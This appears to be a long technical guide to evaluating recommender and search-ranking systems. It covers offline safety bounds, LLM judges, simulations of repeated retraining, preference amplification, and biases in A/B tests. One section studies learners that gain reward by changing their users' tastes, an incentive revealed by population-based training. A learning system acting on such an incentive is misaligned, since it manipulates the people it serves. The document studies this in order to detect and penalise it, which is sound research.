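Here N is the number of logged searches, T is the average number of results a user looks at per page, and δ is the accepted probability that the true number of clicks is below this value. D measures how differently the two policies distribute users' attention. Each document's share of attention under the new policy is squared and divided by its share under the old one, and the results are summed over documents and averaged over queries. D is 1 when both policies distribute attention identically.

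The penalty comes from a two-step proof. The first step shows that the variance of the estimated clicks is at most T × D / N if users follow the examination model. The second applies Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a known variance can exceed its average by a given amount.

In the two-result example, T is 1.5, and the old order gives A two thirds of the attention and B one third. Keeping the order gives D = 1, and swapping the results gives D = 1.5. With δ at 5% and 1,000 searches, the penalty is 0.169 for keeping the order and 0.207 for swapping. The swap therefore needs an estimated gain of at least 0.038 clicks per search to make up the difference. A swap gains half the difference between the two results' click rates, so B's estimated click rate has to be about 7.6 percentage points higher than A's. With 100,000 searches, it has to be only 0.76 points higher.

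The guarantee is weaker than Gupta and colleagues' statement that models trained in this way will, with high confidence, never worsen the user experience. The formula subtracts a penalty even from the production order itself. In the example, that order gets 0.6 clicks per search, but the formula guarantees only about 0.43 after 1,000 searches. The proof also assumes that the policy was chosen without looking at the log, whereas training searches many policies for the one with the highest value on that same log. The highest of many noisy values tends to be too high, so an evaluator should recompute the bound from clicks not used in training.

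The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Gupta and colleagues used three public collections of search results with expert grades. They trained a production ranker on 3% of the grades, simulated clicks on its top five results and trained new models on those clicks. The table gives the quality of the top five results on a scale where 1 is a perfect order:

| | Yahoo | Microsoft | Istella |
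|---|---|---|---|
| Production ranker | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| Weighted clicks, 400 searches | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| Same with the penalty, 400 searches | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |
| Weighted clicks, 1 billion searches | 0.730 | 0.481 | 0.706 |
| Same with the penalty, 1 billion searches | 0.730 | 0.480 | 0.706 |

With the penalty, the new model matched the production ranker after about 125 searches on the Yahoo data, 350 on Microsoft's and 400 on Istella's. Without it, the model needed about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000, so the penalty reduced the number of searches needed by 89% to 97%. The penalty did no measurable harm once data were plentiful.

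An older penalty, which compares whole rankings instead of shares of attention, made results worse. On the Istella data, it lowered the score after 400 searches to 0.449. It treats two rankings as completely different even if they differ only near the bottom of the page, so it pushes the model to copy the exact pages in the log.

All of these clicks came from a simulation in which users followed the examination model that the proof assumes. Real users may not follow it, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

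### Guarantees without a model of the user

The same researchers tried to remove this dependence in their 2024 paper. Their method, proximal ranking policy optimisation, limits how much credit training gives for moving a document, which keeps the new ranking close to the old one regardless of the click data. DCG, the ranking measure from the Baidu test, gives a document at rank *k* a weight of 1/log₂(*k* + 1), so a move from rank 6 to rank 4 raises its weight by about 21%. If the operator caps the credited increase at 15%, a document from rank 6 earns no extra credit for rising above rank 4, and one from rank 4 earns none for rising above rank 3. A similar limit applies to demotions.

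Gupta and colleagues prove that for any loss in ranking quality the operator is willing to accept, some setting of the caps keeps the actual loss within that limit. The proof requires no assumptions about why users click. However, the caps limit improvements as much as losses.

To test this, the researchers simulated users who were more likely to click the worse results, as people might in an organised attempt to manipulate the search engine. With fixed caps, the largest drops in ranking quality were about 12% on the Yahoo data, 10% on Microsoft's and 20% on Istella's. A method with a penalty like the one in the 2023 paper did far worse, because its penalty fades as clicks accumulate and the model then learns from the misleading clicks.

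But the best results with honest clicks came from looser caps than the ones that protected against hostile clicks. For the main comparison, the researchers widened the caps as data arrived, so that after 100,000 searches a document's weight could change by a factor of 1,000, which is almost no limit. With these settings, the method learned as well as its best competitor, but hostile clicks could eventually mislead it too. An operator therefore has to choose between lasting protection and full use of the data.

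### Learning by small swaps

An operator can also limit the damage while learning from live users. *BubbleRank* (Li, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) starts from the production engine's list and randomly swaps only neighbouring results. The algorithm may swap ranks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on in one search, then 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on in the next. It learns from a pair only when the user clicks exactly one of the two results. Once one result is far enough ahead of the other, the algorithm ranks it higher and stops swapping them.

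Each result stays within one place of its position in the current best list. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a page of K results never has more than K/2 more pairs in the wrong order than the original list. For ten results, that is 5 of the 45 pairs.

BubbleRank never broke this limit in simulations of clicks for 100 frequent Yandex queries, using three models of user behaviour. A rival algorithm, TopRank, broke it 57 to 84 times in the first 100 searches, depending on the model, because it begins by shuffling the results. BubbleRank's caution made it learn more slowly over the full 5 million searches. With the settings in the proof, if a result receives two thirds of the deciding clicks, the algorithm needs about 2,200 deciding clicks before it fixes the order. A good result at the bottom of the page must go through this at every step up, starting at ranks where few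 users look.

The algorithm learns about each query separately, so it is of little use for rare ones. It also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, so wrongly moving a page that lists a dangerous dose of a medicine from rank 2 to rank 1 counts the same as wrongly swapping two recipes.

### What fifty safe updates can lose

All these methods compare the new policy with the previous one using only clicks or relevance estimated from clicks, so they would not detect a loss in anything those measures don't capture. The experiments treat the production ranker as safe because it already serves users.

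Suppose each update preserves clicks, and so passes a test based on clicks, but reduces the accuracy of the medical pages users see by 1% of its current level. After 50 updates, or about a year of weekly retraining, about 60% of the original accuracy (0.99⁵⁰) would remain. If accuracy instead rose or fell by 1% at random each week, the changes would mostly cancel, typically leaving a net change of about 7% in either direction. But training on clicks could lower accuracy steadily if pages that promise quick cures attract more clicks.

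The statistical guarantee also weakens over repeated updates. If each update has an independent 5% chance that the true performance lies below its bound, the chance that this happens at least once in 50 updates is 92%. Most such failures would probably be small, but an operator can't claim 95% confidence that the whole series is safe.

An operator can avoid some of this by measuring the harm directly and comparing every release with the same frozen reference policy. If the reference policy chooses partly at random, the operator can also use the log from its users for offline estimates. These estimates become less precise as the production policy diverges from the reference policy. In the X/Y example, a later policy that showed Y 95% of the time would reduce the effective sample from 155 to 111.

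### Language models in place of users

A language model can compare two lists of recommendations without a record of users seeing them, so it could in principle judge items like Z. Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2026), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, tested this on Spotify playlists and news articles. They gave a model a user's past items and two lists of ten, and asked which list the user would prefer. Language models often change their answer when the two options are swapped, so the researchers asked six times, three in each order, and took the majority.

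They had no real users to ask, so they checked the answers against a score computed from logged data. The score combined how well a list matched the user's recorded behaviour with the list's novelty, its diversity and the number of unexpected items in it that the user had liked. The best model's answers matched this score on 66% of pairs, compared with at most about half for a coin toss. That model usually failed to call a tie when the two lists were identical.

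The paper reports a strong negative correlation (−0.50 to −0.69) between the size of the difference in score and the judge's accuracy, and presents this as a sign of reliability. This is puzzling because, taken literally, it means the judge was right less often when the difference was larger. An operator should check this relationship on its own data before using such a judge.

The judge also ranked six recommenders. The table compares its ranking with those from three versions of the score, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

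| Method | Score based mostly on accuracy | Score based mostly on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Pseudoinverse estimator, designed for whole lists | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Language-model judge | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The judge also scored 0.40 on the third version, which weighted all the measures equally. Bonin and colleagues emphasise that the judge's results varied less than those of the other two methods. But a judge that ranked at random would also score consistently, near zero each time. With only six recommenders, none of the results was statistically significant. When the researchers extended the test to 30 versions of the recommenders, the off-policy estimators' reversal on diversity became significant, and the judge's results still varied less.

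In these tests, the estimators scored lists by something close to accuracy, because the logged behaviour rewarded that, and they failed when the goal was different. The judge was less sensitive to the choice of goal, but the tests did not show that it could identify the most accurate recommender. It also needs items that a reader could understand from a title or description, so it can't be used for systems that represent items only as numbers.

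Bonin and colleagues did not compare the judge with a live A/B test, and they propose using it only to decide which candidates to test live. Today's best language models are newer than the ones they used and may do better, but they would also need to be checked against live tests. An operator with a record of past A/B tests can do this easily by giving the judge the lists from both policies in each test and counting how often it picks the policy that users preferred. Picking the winner in 14 of 20 past tests would be weak evidence that the judge works, since random guessing does at least that well about 6% of the time.

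## Simulating repeated retraining

An offline estimate of a new policy does not follow users' clicks into the next round of training, where a small change can grow. Suppose weight-loss videos make up 10% of a feed, and users click 22% of the ones they see but only 20% of other videos. Each weekly retraining gives a topic the same share of the feed as it had of the previous week's clicks. After one retraining, the share of weight-loss videos is (0.10 × 0.22) / (0.10 × 0.22 + 0.90 × 0.20), or 10.9%. This is 1.09 times the starting share, well within the limit of 1.25 in the video claim. The share after twelve retrainings depends on how users react to seeing more:

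| Assumption about users | After 1 retraining | After 12 retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes stay fixed | 10.9% | 26% |
| Users tire of the topic: the click rate falls by 1 point for each point of the feed above 10% | 10.9% | 12% |
| Users grow fonder of it: the click rate rises by 1 point for every 10 points above 10% | 10.9% | 35% |

All three assumptions fit the original log equally well because they predict the same clicks when the topic's share is 10%. Compared with a frozen policy that keeps the share at 10%, the feed stays within the limit only if users tire of the topic.

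The share more than doubles even if nobody's tastes change. This is exposure drift, a change over time in what the system shows. Only the last two rows include a preference shift, which is a change in users' own tastes or views caused by what the system has shown them.

### The steps of a simulation

A simulation of the loop needs a model of how users choose, a model of how exposure changes them, the policy, and the code that retrains it. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

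1. Fit the user models to real logs, and train the starting policy on logs from the same period.
2. Let the policy choose a feed for each simulated user.
3. Draw each user's clicks from the choice model.
4. Update users' tastes according to what they saw.
5. Retrain the policy on the simulated clicks, with the same code, weights and data window as the live system.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for as many retrainings as the harm claim covers, and record the harm measure each time.
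7. Run everything again with the comparison policy, using the same users and the same random draws.
8. Repeat both runs with new random draws to see how much the difference between them varies.

The study by Barlacchi and colleagues illustrates how the comparison in step 7 can change the conclusion. They simulated two years of choices by 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, with monthly retraining and eight different recommenders. Each choice had a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of coming from the 20 recommended items. Otherwise the user chose independently from a pool of generally popular items (40%), the user's own most frequent choices (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%). The researchers tried adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, with five runs of each.

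They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to one item. On Last.fm, listeners who relied more on recommendations had more even consumption at the end of the two years. On Amazon this effect was small, but total sales became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient of total sales was 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0% and 0.95 at 100%. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. For example, if ten people who each buy only their favourite tea all start buying the same recommended coffee as well, each person's shopping becomes more varied, but the shop's sales become more concentrated on one product.

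Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain for individuals is an illusion, because each person's consumption became less even from month to month at every adoption rate. But this also happened at 0% adoption, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The user model itself encourages repetition by drawing 40% of the pool from each person's most frequent choices. With recommendations, Last.fm listeners' consumption still became less even over time, but it was more even than in the 0% run.

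The result also depends on how narrowing is measured. Someone who plays two artists 50 times each has a Gini coefficient of 0, while someone who plays one artist 81 times and 19 others once each has 0.76, despite hearing ten times as many artists. An evaluator worried about narrowing should also count the different items.

### Facebook's model of preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add an explicit rule for how users change. Their system gives each item a score *s* for each user, much as X's retrieval model does. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(*s*), so a positive score means a chance above 50%. In their model, users react a little more strongly than the system predicts:

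actual chance = σ(*s*) + γ × *a* × *r*(*s*), where *r*(*s*) = 2.33 × *s* × e^(−*s*²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is influenced. The factor *a* is the distance from the prediction to 100% for a positive score and to 0% for a negative one, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, the system predicts 67% but the user likes the item 83% of the time. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88% and the extra effect is only half a percentage point, because a firm opinion can shift only a little.

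The system receives more likes than it predicted and raises its score for similar items. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items' features aren't redundant and the system starts with some information about the user's tastes, its estimate of those tastes becomes more extreme with every expected update. If the features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero. The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens.

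The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because it assumes a rule under which users' reactions always exceed the system's predictions. The researchers chose this rule rather than estimating it from logs. With γ = 0, reactions match predictions, and the scores stop changing on average.

The researchers simulated the rule on a catalogue of 100,000 items, varying the share of problematic items from 1% down to 0.1%. At every share, users who initially leaned towards problematic items became increasingly likely to be shown one. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led these users to them. Removing most of the problematic items would therefore not have protected these users, but updating the user's profile more slowly reduced the narrowing.

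Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on Facebook's video feed, among users who saw borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos in a week. For three weeks, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for one group of 37,000 users and left the scores unchanged for a second group of the same size. The first group saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that an operator can reduce repetition without losing engagement. The experiment doesn't show that the users' tastes had drifted, because the researchers measured only exposure and engagement.

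### When a learner profits from changing its users

A training method could also favour policies because they change users in ways that raise the score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away those whose clicks are erratic.

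Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. Training a recommender only on immediate clicks should keep the incentive hidden, because the benefit of changing a user comes later.

The researchers checked this with very small test problems, which they call unit tests. In one, the learner repeatedly chooses between "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one extra point at the next step. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should always defect. That is the desired result, because cooperating represents giving up reward now to change users and earn more later. In the other, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess is zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next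 time.

Ordinary training methods almost always passed the tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but large populations with frequent replacement often failed both tests.

The outer loop reveals the incentive because it compares learners after their earlier choices have affected their scores. A learner that has been cooperating for ten steps now scores 0 points per step, while one that has been defecting scores −0.5. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, although defecting would have scored higher at any single step. The effect appeared even when selection took place after every step, probably because a learner that cooperates now usually cooperated on the previous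 step too. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs even without an outer loop, but only from a starting point that the researchers had set up to produce the failure.

Many companies may apply a similar selection by hand. If engineers run twenty variants for a month, each on a separate group of users, and develop those with the most engagement, they favour variants that have made their users more engaged, by whatever means. This is an inference from the experiments, which involved no company. Still, an evaluator who asks only what a model was trained to predict will miss this selection, so the simulation should include the operator's rule for choosing between models.

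Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner comes next, so selection no longer rewards cooperating. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

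Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time a user saw an article in the top position, that user type became more interested in its topic. Users also came back more often if the top article suited them. These rules built drift into the environment. To test whether the outer loop would increase it, the researchers trained 20 recommenders with population-based training and 20 without, and repeated this 20 times.

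With the outer loop, accuracy rose sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers measured this change by the cosine distance between a user type's initial and current interests, which is 0 if the mix of interests is the same and grows as the mixes diverge. The user base also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps it typically consisted of a single type. They measured this shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would be ln 10, or about 2.3, if all ten types were equally common at first.

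Higher accuracy does not explain all of the extra drift. At the same accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more drift than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. The results held only if the user types were about equally common at the start and the user base could change faster than individual interests.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce drift here. The copies of the environment start with the same users but diverge during training, so the best recommendations for one population may be wrong for the next. An operator who swapped user groups between variants might have the same problem.

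### Predicting a shift and penalising it

A policy trained on immediate clicks may shift users' preferences even when the incentive to do so is kept hidden. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore propose predicting the shift before release and training the policy to avoid it.

The researchers use logs to learn how tastes change. A neural network estimates a user's current tastes from the lists the user has seen and the choices the user has made. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns those tastes and the next list into a probability for each item. Training adjusts the network so that the items users actually chose get high probabilities. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers let the policy produce a list, draw a simulated choice, add both to the user's history and repeat. They have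 to specify the choice model, but not how exposure changes tastes.

The researchers then compare the predicted tastes with two baselines: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They score the items the user chose under the new policy by how much value those items would have had according to each baseline. If a policy turns a gardening enthusiast into a keen follower of celebrity gossip, the gossip brings high engagement but has little value by the person's original tastes. The penalised training objective adds the two baseline scores to ordinary engagement, weighting all three equally.

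Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe real users' tastes directly. They made some tastes easier to satisfy than others, which gave a policy trained for long-term engagement a reason to push users towards them. The table gives the results for policies trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users change:

| Training goal | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by natural tastes |
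|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate engagement, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term engagement, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy gained the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that had negative value by either baseline. The policy trained on immediate engagement moved users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty worked well, but it reduced the long-term policy's engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as "slightly lower".

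A real operator would have to rely on the learned model of users. Carroll and colleagues trained theirs on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The model ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the worst one, the unpenalised long-term policy. That policy's estimated value by natural tastes was +2.05, but its true value was −1.09, so an evaluator who rejected every policy with a negative score would have approved it. A model this inaccurate is safer for choosing between policies than for checking one policy against a fixed limit.

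Someone also has to decide which shifts are acceptable, and neither baseline is neutral. If the baseline is a user's starting tastes, every change counts as a loss, even when a person recovering from an eating disorder stops wanting diet videos. A baseline of random recommendations depends on what the catalogue contains. If 30% of it promotes gambling, the resulting interest in gambling counts as natural. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless policies.

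Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change people's tastes from adding an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive because people should be free to change their minds, for instance after hearing a good argument. I think this is a strong objection to penalizing all change, but a weaker one to penalizing one kind of change that somebody has already identified as harmful. For the video claim, the penalty could apply only to changes in interest in weight-loss videos, with the frozen reference policy as the baseline. The person who sets the harm limit could also set the penalty's weight.

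### Clicks that no user made

The simulations so far assume that every click comes from a person choosing between real items. Two studies from 2026 drop that assumption.

Some newer recommenders use a language model to write user profiles, invent extra training examples or produce the recommendations. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) took one system of each kind through five periods of recommendation and retraining, using data on films, books and local businesses. In their main test, each user consumed everything the system recommended, and those items went into the next training set. They present this as a stress test, not a realistic forecast.

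Errors persisted from one period to the next. The system that wrote profiles guessed the wrong occupation for 93% of film viewers and was no better after five periods. It often chose "film critic", which was not among the recorded occupations. The system that directly generated recommendations gave nonexistent titles in 4% of cases for films, 7% for books and 13% for businesses. Overall, recommendations also shifted further towards popular items over successive periods.

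Park and colleagues then examined which item in each user's history received the most attention in the film recommendation model. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item that the system itself had recommended in an earlier period. The study shows how a system's own output can come to dominate its training data. It can't show a shift in preferences, because the simulated users accept every recommendation and have no tastes to change.

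Organised groups can also add clicks on purpose. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated 200 accounts and 1,000 items, with fake accounts trying to promote 40 of the items. They measured what share of genuine users' recommendations went to those 40 items, then subtracted the share in a matched run with no fake activity.

With random recommendations, a coordinated campaign of 1,120 interactions had practically no effect on the promoted items' share. When the system ranked items by popularity, the campaign raised that share by 14 percentage points on film data and 47 points on music data. A trained graph-based recommender was harder to manipulate. In tests on nine films, fake profiles had essentially no effect at injection rates up to 15%, but at 25% they raised the promoted film's share by about 3.5 points. Profiles that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect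 at any rate. The successful ones also interacted with popular films, which linked them to genuine users.

Li and colleagues say that they did not calibrate their simulated users to real behaviour, so 15% is not a safe threshold for a real platform. An evaluator can still use a matched run, adding fake accounts to a simulation of the operator's own system to see whether a manipulation that looks small in one week's log grows after retraining.

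### Checking a simulator against real logs

Repeating a simulation reduces random variation but doesn't correct a wrong model of users. An evaluator can test the user model on data that wasn't used to build it, starting with how well it predicts the next choices of held-out users. Carroll and colleagues found that the error on such predictions fell as their choice model came closer to the truth. This suggests that an operator can compare choice models using clicks alone, even though it cannot observe users' tastes.

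Predicting the next choice is too easy to be the only test. All three assumptions about weight-loss videos would pass it on a log from weeks when the share stayed at 10%. A harder test is to fit the simulator to data from January through March, run it for April through June with the policies that actually served users, and compare the results with the real log. The evaluator should check the topic's share of the feed, the number of users with very high exposure, and how often people returned. The simulator should also predict these measures better than assuming that nothing changes.

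The simulator must also work for policies unlike the ones that produced its data, because it will be used to judge a new policy. The evaluator can check this with old A/B tests by fitting the simulator to users who received one policy and predicting what happened to those who received the other. Carroll and colleagues' model passed a test of this kind on simulated users. It closely reproduced how their tastes would change under random recommendations, although its training data included none from that policy.

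None of these checks fully separates a change in users' tastes from good prediction by the policy. If people who saw more weight-loss videos in March clicked more of them in April, exposure may have increased their interest, or the policy may have shown more of the videos to people whose interest was already growing. Random variation in what users see can separate the two explanations, provided the log records the probability of showing each item.

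Two user models may pass every available check and still predict different outcomes. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing one choice model with another significantly changed the predicted diversity. With Park and colleagues' film recommender, for example, recall (the share of users' actual choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6% over the five periods if users consumed only recommendations, but rose by 24% if half of what they consumed was their own choice. An operator can narrow such differences by measuring how much of its users' consumption comes from recommendations.

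Averaging the predictions would be a mistake, because the three assumptions about weight-loss videos give an average of about 24% after twelve retrainings, a result that none of them produces alone. If the feed stays within the limit in every plausible model, the simulation is some evidence of safety, although the models may share a flaw. If the feed exceeds the limit in even one plausible model that the data can't rule out, the simulation has not shown that the policy is safe.

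The operator could investigate this disagreement by lowering the share of weight-loss videos from 10% to 6% for a random group of users. If people tire of the topic, and the effect works the same way in both directions, that group's click rate on these videos should rise from 22% to 26%. It should stay at 22% if tastes are fixed, and fall to 21.6% if exposure makes people fonder of the topic. About 1,800 displays of such videos per group would usually be enough to detect the 4-point rise, though more would be needed if the same users account for many of them. Detecting the 0.4-point fall would take around 170,000, but the operator doesn't need to detect it, because the feed exceeds the limit whether tastes are fixed or grow with exposure.

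The operator could also change the policy so that it matters less which assumption is correct. A rule that weight-loss videos may never exceed 12% of anyone's feed would keep their share within 1.2 times the starting level under all three assumptions. But it would not cap the number of such videos, which is what the video claim is about.

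## Running live experiments on a system that learns from its users

An A/B test measures how real people respond to both policies, so it doesn't depend on a model of users. But on a system that keeps retraining, both policies usually learn from the same pool of clicks, so each affects the other's results. Most tests also end after a week or two, before slower effects can appear.

### When both groups train on the same clicks

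Suppose an operator tests a policy that explores by showing more new videos to find out which are good. Under the production policy, users make 10 clicks per 100 videos displayed. Many new videos are poor, so showing more of them lowers that rate by 0.3. But if every user had the exploring policy, the good videos it discovered would add 1 click per 100, so releasing it to everyone would raise the rate from 10 to 10.7.

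In the test, only half the users get the exploring policy, so the system makes about half as many discoveries, worth 0.5 clicks. Both models train on the pooled clicks, so both learn which new videos are good. The exploring group makes 10 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 10.2 clicks, while the control group makes 10.5 because it benefits from the discoveries without losing 0.3 clicks to exploring. The test therefore shows a loss of 0.3, although a full release would bring a gain of 0.7. If the control model gained only 0.1 from the discoveries, the test would show a gain of only 0.1.

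Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this distortion symbiosis bias. An ordinary A/B test assumes that a user's outcome depends only on the policy that user receives. Here it also depends on the policies other users receive, because the system trains on their clicks too. The result should include a policy's effect on its own future training data, which would continue after release, but not its effect on the other policy's training data, since only one policy would be released.

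The same bias can hide harm. Suppose users see 10 weight-loss videos a week under the production policy and would see 14 if everyone had the new one. Two of the four extra videos come from the new ranking rule, and two come from the clicks it adds to the training data. In a pooled test with equal groups, the new policy's users see 13 (10 + 2 from the rule + 1 from the clicks) and the control group sees 11 (10 + 1 from the clicks). The measured ratio is about 1.18, within the limit of 1.25 in the video claim, but the true ratio is 1.4. A comparison with a frozen reference policy would give 1.3, which exceeds the limit, because the new clicks can't retrain a frozen model and its users would still see 10.

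### Keeping the two policies apart

Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that reduce the bias. The table applies them to the exploring policy, using a simple model from their paper in which each policy learns from similar users. The figures leave out any losses both models incur from having less data or fewer videos, which cancel out if they are equal.

| Design | Exploring policy | Production policy | Difference |
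|---|---|---|---|
| Each policy released to everyone | 10.7 | 10.0 | +0.7 |
| Ordinary test with pooled data | 10.2 | 10.5 | −0.3 |
| Separate training data | 10.2 | 10.0 | +0.2 |
| Users and videos both split | 10.2 | 10.0 | +0.2 |
| Clusters of similar users | 10.6 | 10.1 | +0.5 |

With separate training data, each model learns only from its own group's clicks. The estimate in the example then has the right sign but still understates the gain, because half the users make only half the discoveries. Unequal groups make the problem worse. If the new policy gets 1% of users, its model trains on 1% of the clicks but is compared with a model trained on the other 99%. The operator can avoid this imbalance by giving a control group of the same size its own model and leaving everyone else out of the comparison. Maintaining two sets of data and models also takes engineering work. Li, Wang and Wang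 (2025) argue in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this doesn't scale well for companies that run many tests in parallel.

Splitting the videos as well as the users removes more of the links between the groups, because no video collects clicks from both. Each policy can then choose from only half the catalogue, which disadvantages a policy that is good at searching a large one. The split also halves the supply of weight-loss videos, so an evaluator can't compare the resulting counts directly with a weekly cap.

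In the cluster design, the operator groups users with similar tastes into clusters and assigns each cluster to one of the two policies. In the table, 80% of what a model learns about a user comes from that user's own cluster, which means little information passes between the two policies. Each model can still train on all the data.

Assigning users by cluster makes the estimated effect less precise, however, because people in the same cluster resemble each other. Suppose a million users fall into 100 equal clusters, and differences between clusters account for 0.1% of the variation in clicks. The variance of the estimate is then about 11 times (1 + 9,999 × 0.001) what it would be if the operator assigned users individually. The million users provide about as much information as 91,000 independent ones.

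An operator could instead switch all users back and forth between the two policies. This avoids interference within each period, but the data from one period still train the model for the next. Demand may also change between periods for unrelated reasons, such as the weather.

Brennan and colleagues tested the three designs on 100 simulated users and 1,000 items. In the comparisons they report, all three reduced the bias. Splitting both users and items usually worked best and using clusters usually worked worst, though clusters did not introduce an opposite bias from a lack of data. In the most severe cases, the ordinary test overestimated the rate at which users took up recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

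They also found signs of the bias in a test on a large commercial recommender, where the new policy promoted recently published content in some countries. In the control countries, people whose tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries also watched more recent content. This relation was almost absent among the treated countries, which suggests that the benefit spread mainly from treated to control countries. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous, and countries with similar tastes may follow the same trends for other reasons.

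### When a pooled test still picks the better policy

An operator that only needs to know which policy is better can tolerate some error in the size of the difference. Li and colleagues therefore studied when a pooled test gets the sign of the difference right. They used multi-armed bandits, a standard model in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and learns from the results.

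The running example is a website that recommends cleaning companies. Suppose one company satisfies 80% of its customers and another satisfies 20%. A "greedy" policy tries each company once and then always recommends the one with the better average so far. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the good company disappoints its first customer and the bad one pleases its first. The good company's average is then 0, and the bad company's can never fall to 0, so the policy never recommends the good company again. The policy's total loss then grows in proportion to the number of customers.

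Now suppose the website tests this greedy policy against one that sometimes tries each company again, and pools the ratings from both. The exploring policy collects new ratings for the good company, and the greedy policy uses them to correct its mistake. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the exploring policy's loss keeps growing. The test therefore favours the greedy policy, although it would do much worse alone.

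The pooled test correctly shows which policy is better if the worse one is worse because it explores too much. That policy keeps wasting recommendations on exploration even when it can learn from the other's data. Li and colleagues prove this result for two standard families of exploration algorithms. A pooled test is therefore most misleading when a company that explores too little tests a policy that explores more.

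An operator often won't know which situation it is in, but there may be a warning sign when it increases the new policy's share of users in stages. If giving more users to the apparent winner lowers the average outcome across both groups, the winner may depend on the loser's exploration. In the video example, the production policy appears to win by 0.3 clicks at every stage, yet the average changes as follows:

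| Share of users with the exploring policy | Exploring policy | Production policy | Average across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.07 |
| 50% | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.35 |
| 90% | 10.6 | 10.9 | 10.63 |

The average rises as the apparent winner loses users, so the operator should investigate before rejecting the exploring policy. A holiday between two stages could produce the same pattern. To rule that out, the operator could test different shares of users at the same time in randomly chosen regions. Li and colleagues' proofs also assume that the quality of the options stays constant, and they concern the average result over many tests, so a single test can still pick the wrong policy by chance.

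### Keeping some users on the old policy

A long-term holdout is a small random group of users who keep the old policy for months or years after everyone else has switched. It can reveal effects that reverse over time. At Facebook, for example, removing quality terms raised activity for a month but had lowered it after two years.

The operator has to decide how the holdout's model learns. If it trains on everyone's clicks, nearly all of its data will come from users of the new policy, and the symbiosis bias returns. If it trains only on the holdout's clicks, it may perform worse simply because it has little data. If it never retrains, it gradually becomes outdated.

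A small holdout works well for measuring common outcomes but less well for rare harms. On a service with 10 million users, a 1% holdout contains 100,000 people. If about 80% of users are still active after a year, the operator can reliably detect a difference in that rate of about 0.35 percentage points between the holdout and everyone else. But if a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people under the old policy, about ten people in the holdout will experience it, and the operator could easily miss a 50% increase under the new policy.

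The analysis should include everyone the operator assigned to each policy, because the people who leave may be the ones the policy harmed. Suppose 80 of 100 users rate the service 7 out of 10 and the other 20 rate it 3, an average of 6.2. A new policy makes everyone half a point less satisfied, and 15 of the 20 unhappy users leave. The average among those who remain rises to about 6.3, so the service seems to have improved. The operator should count departures as an outcome and try to survey people who have left.

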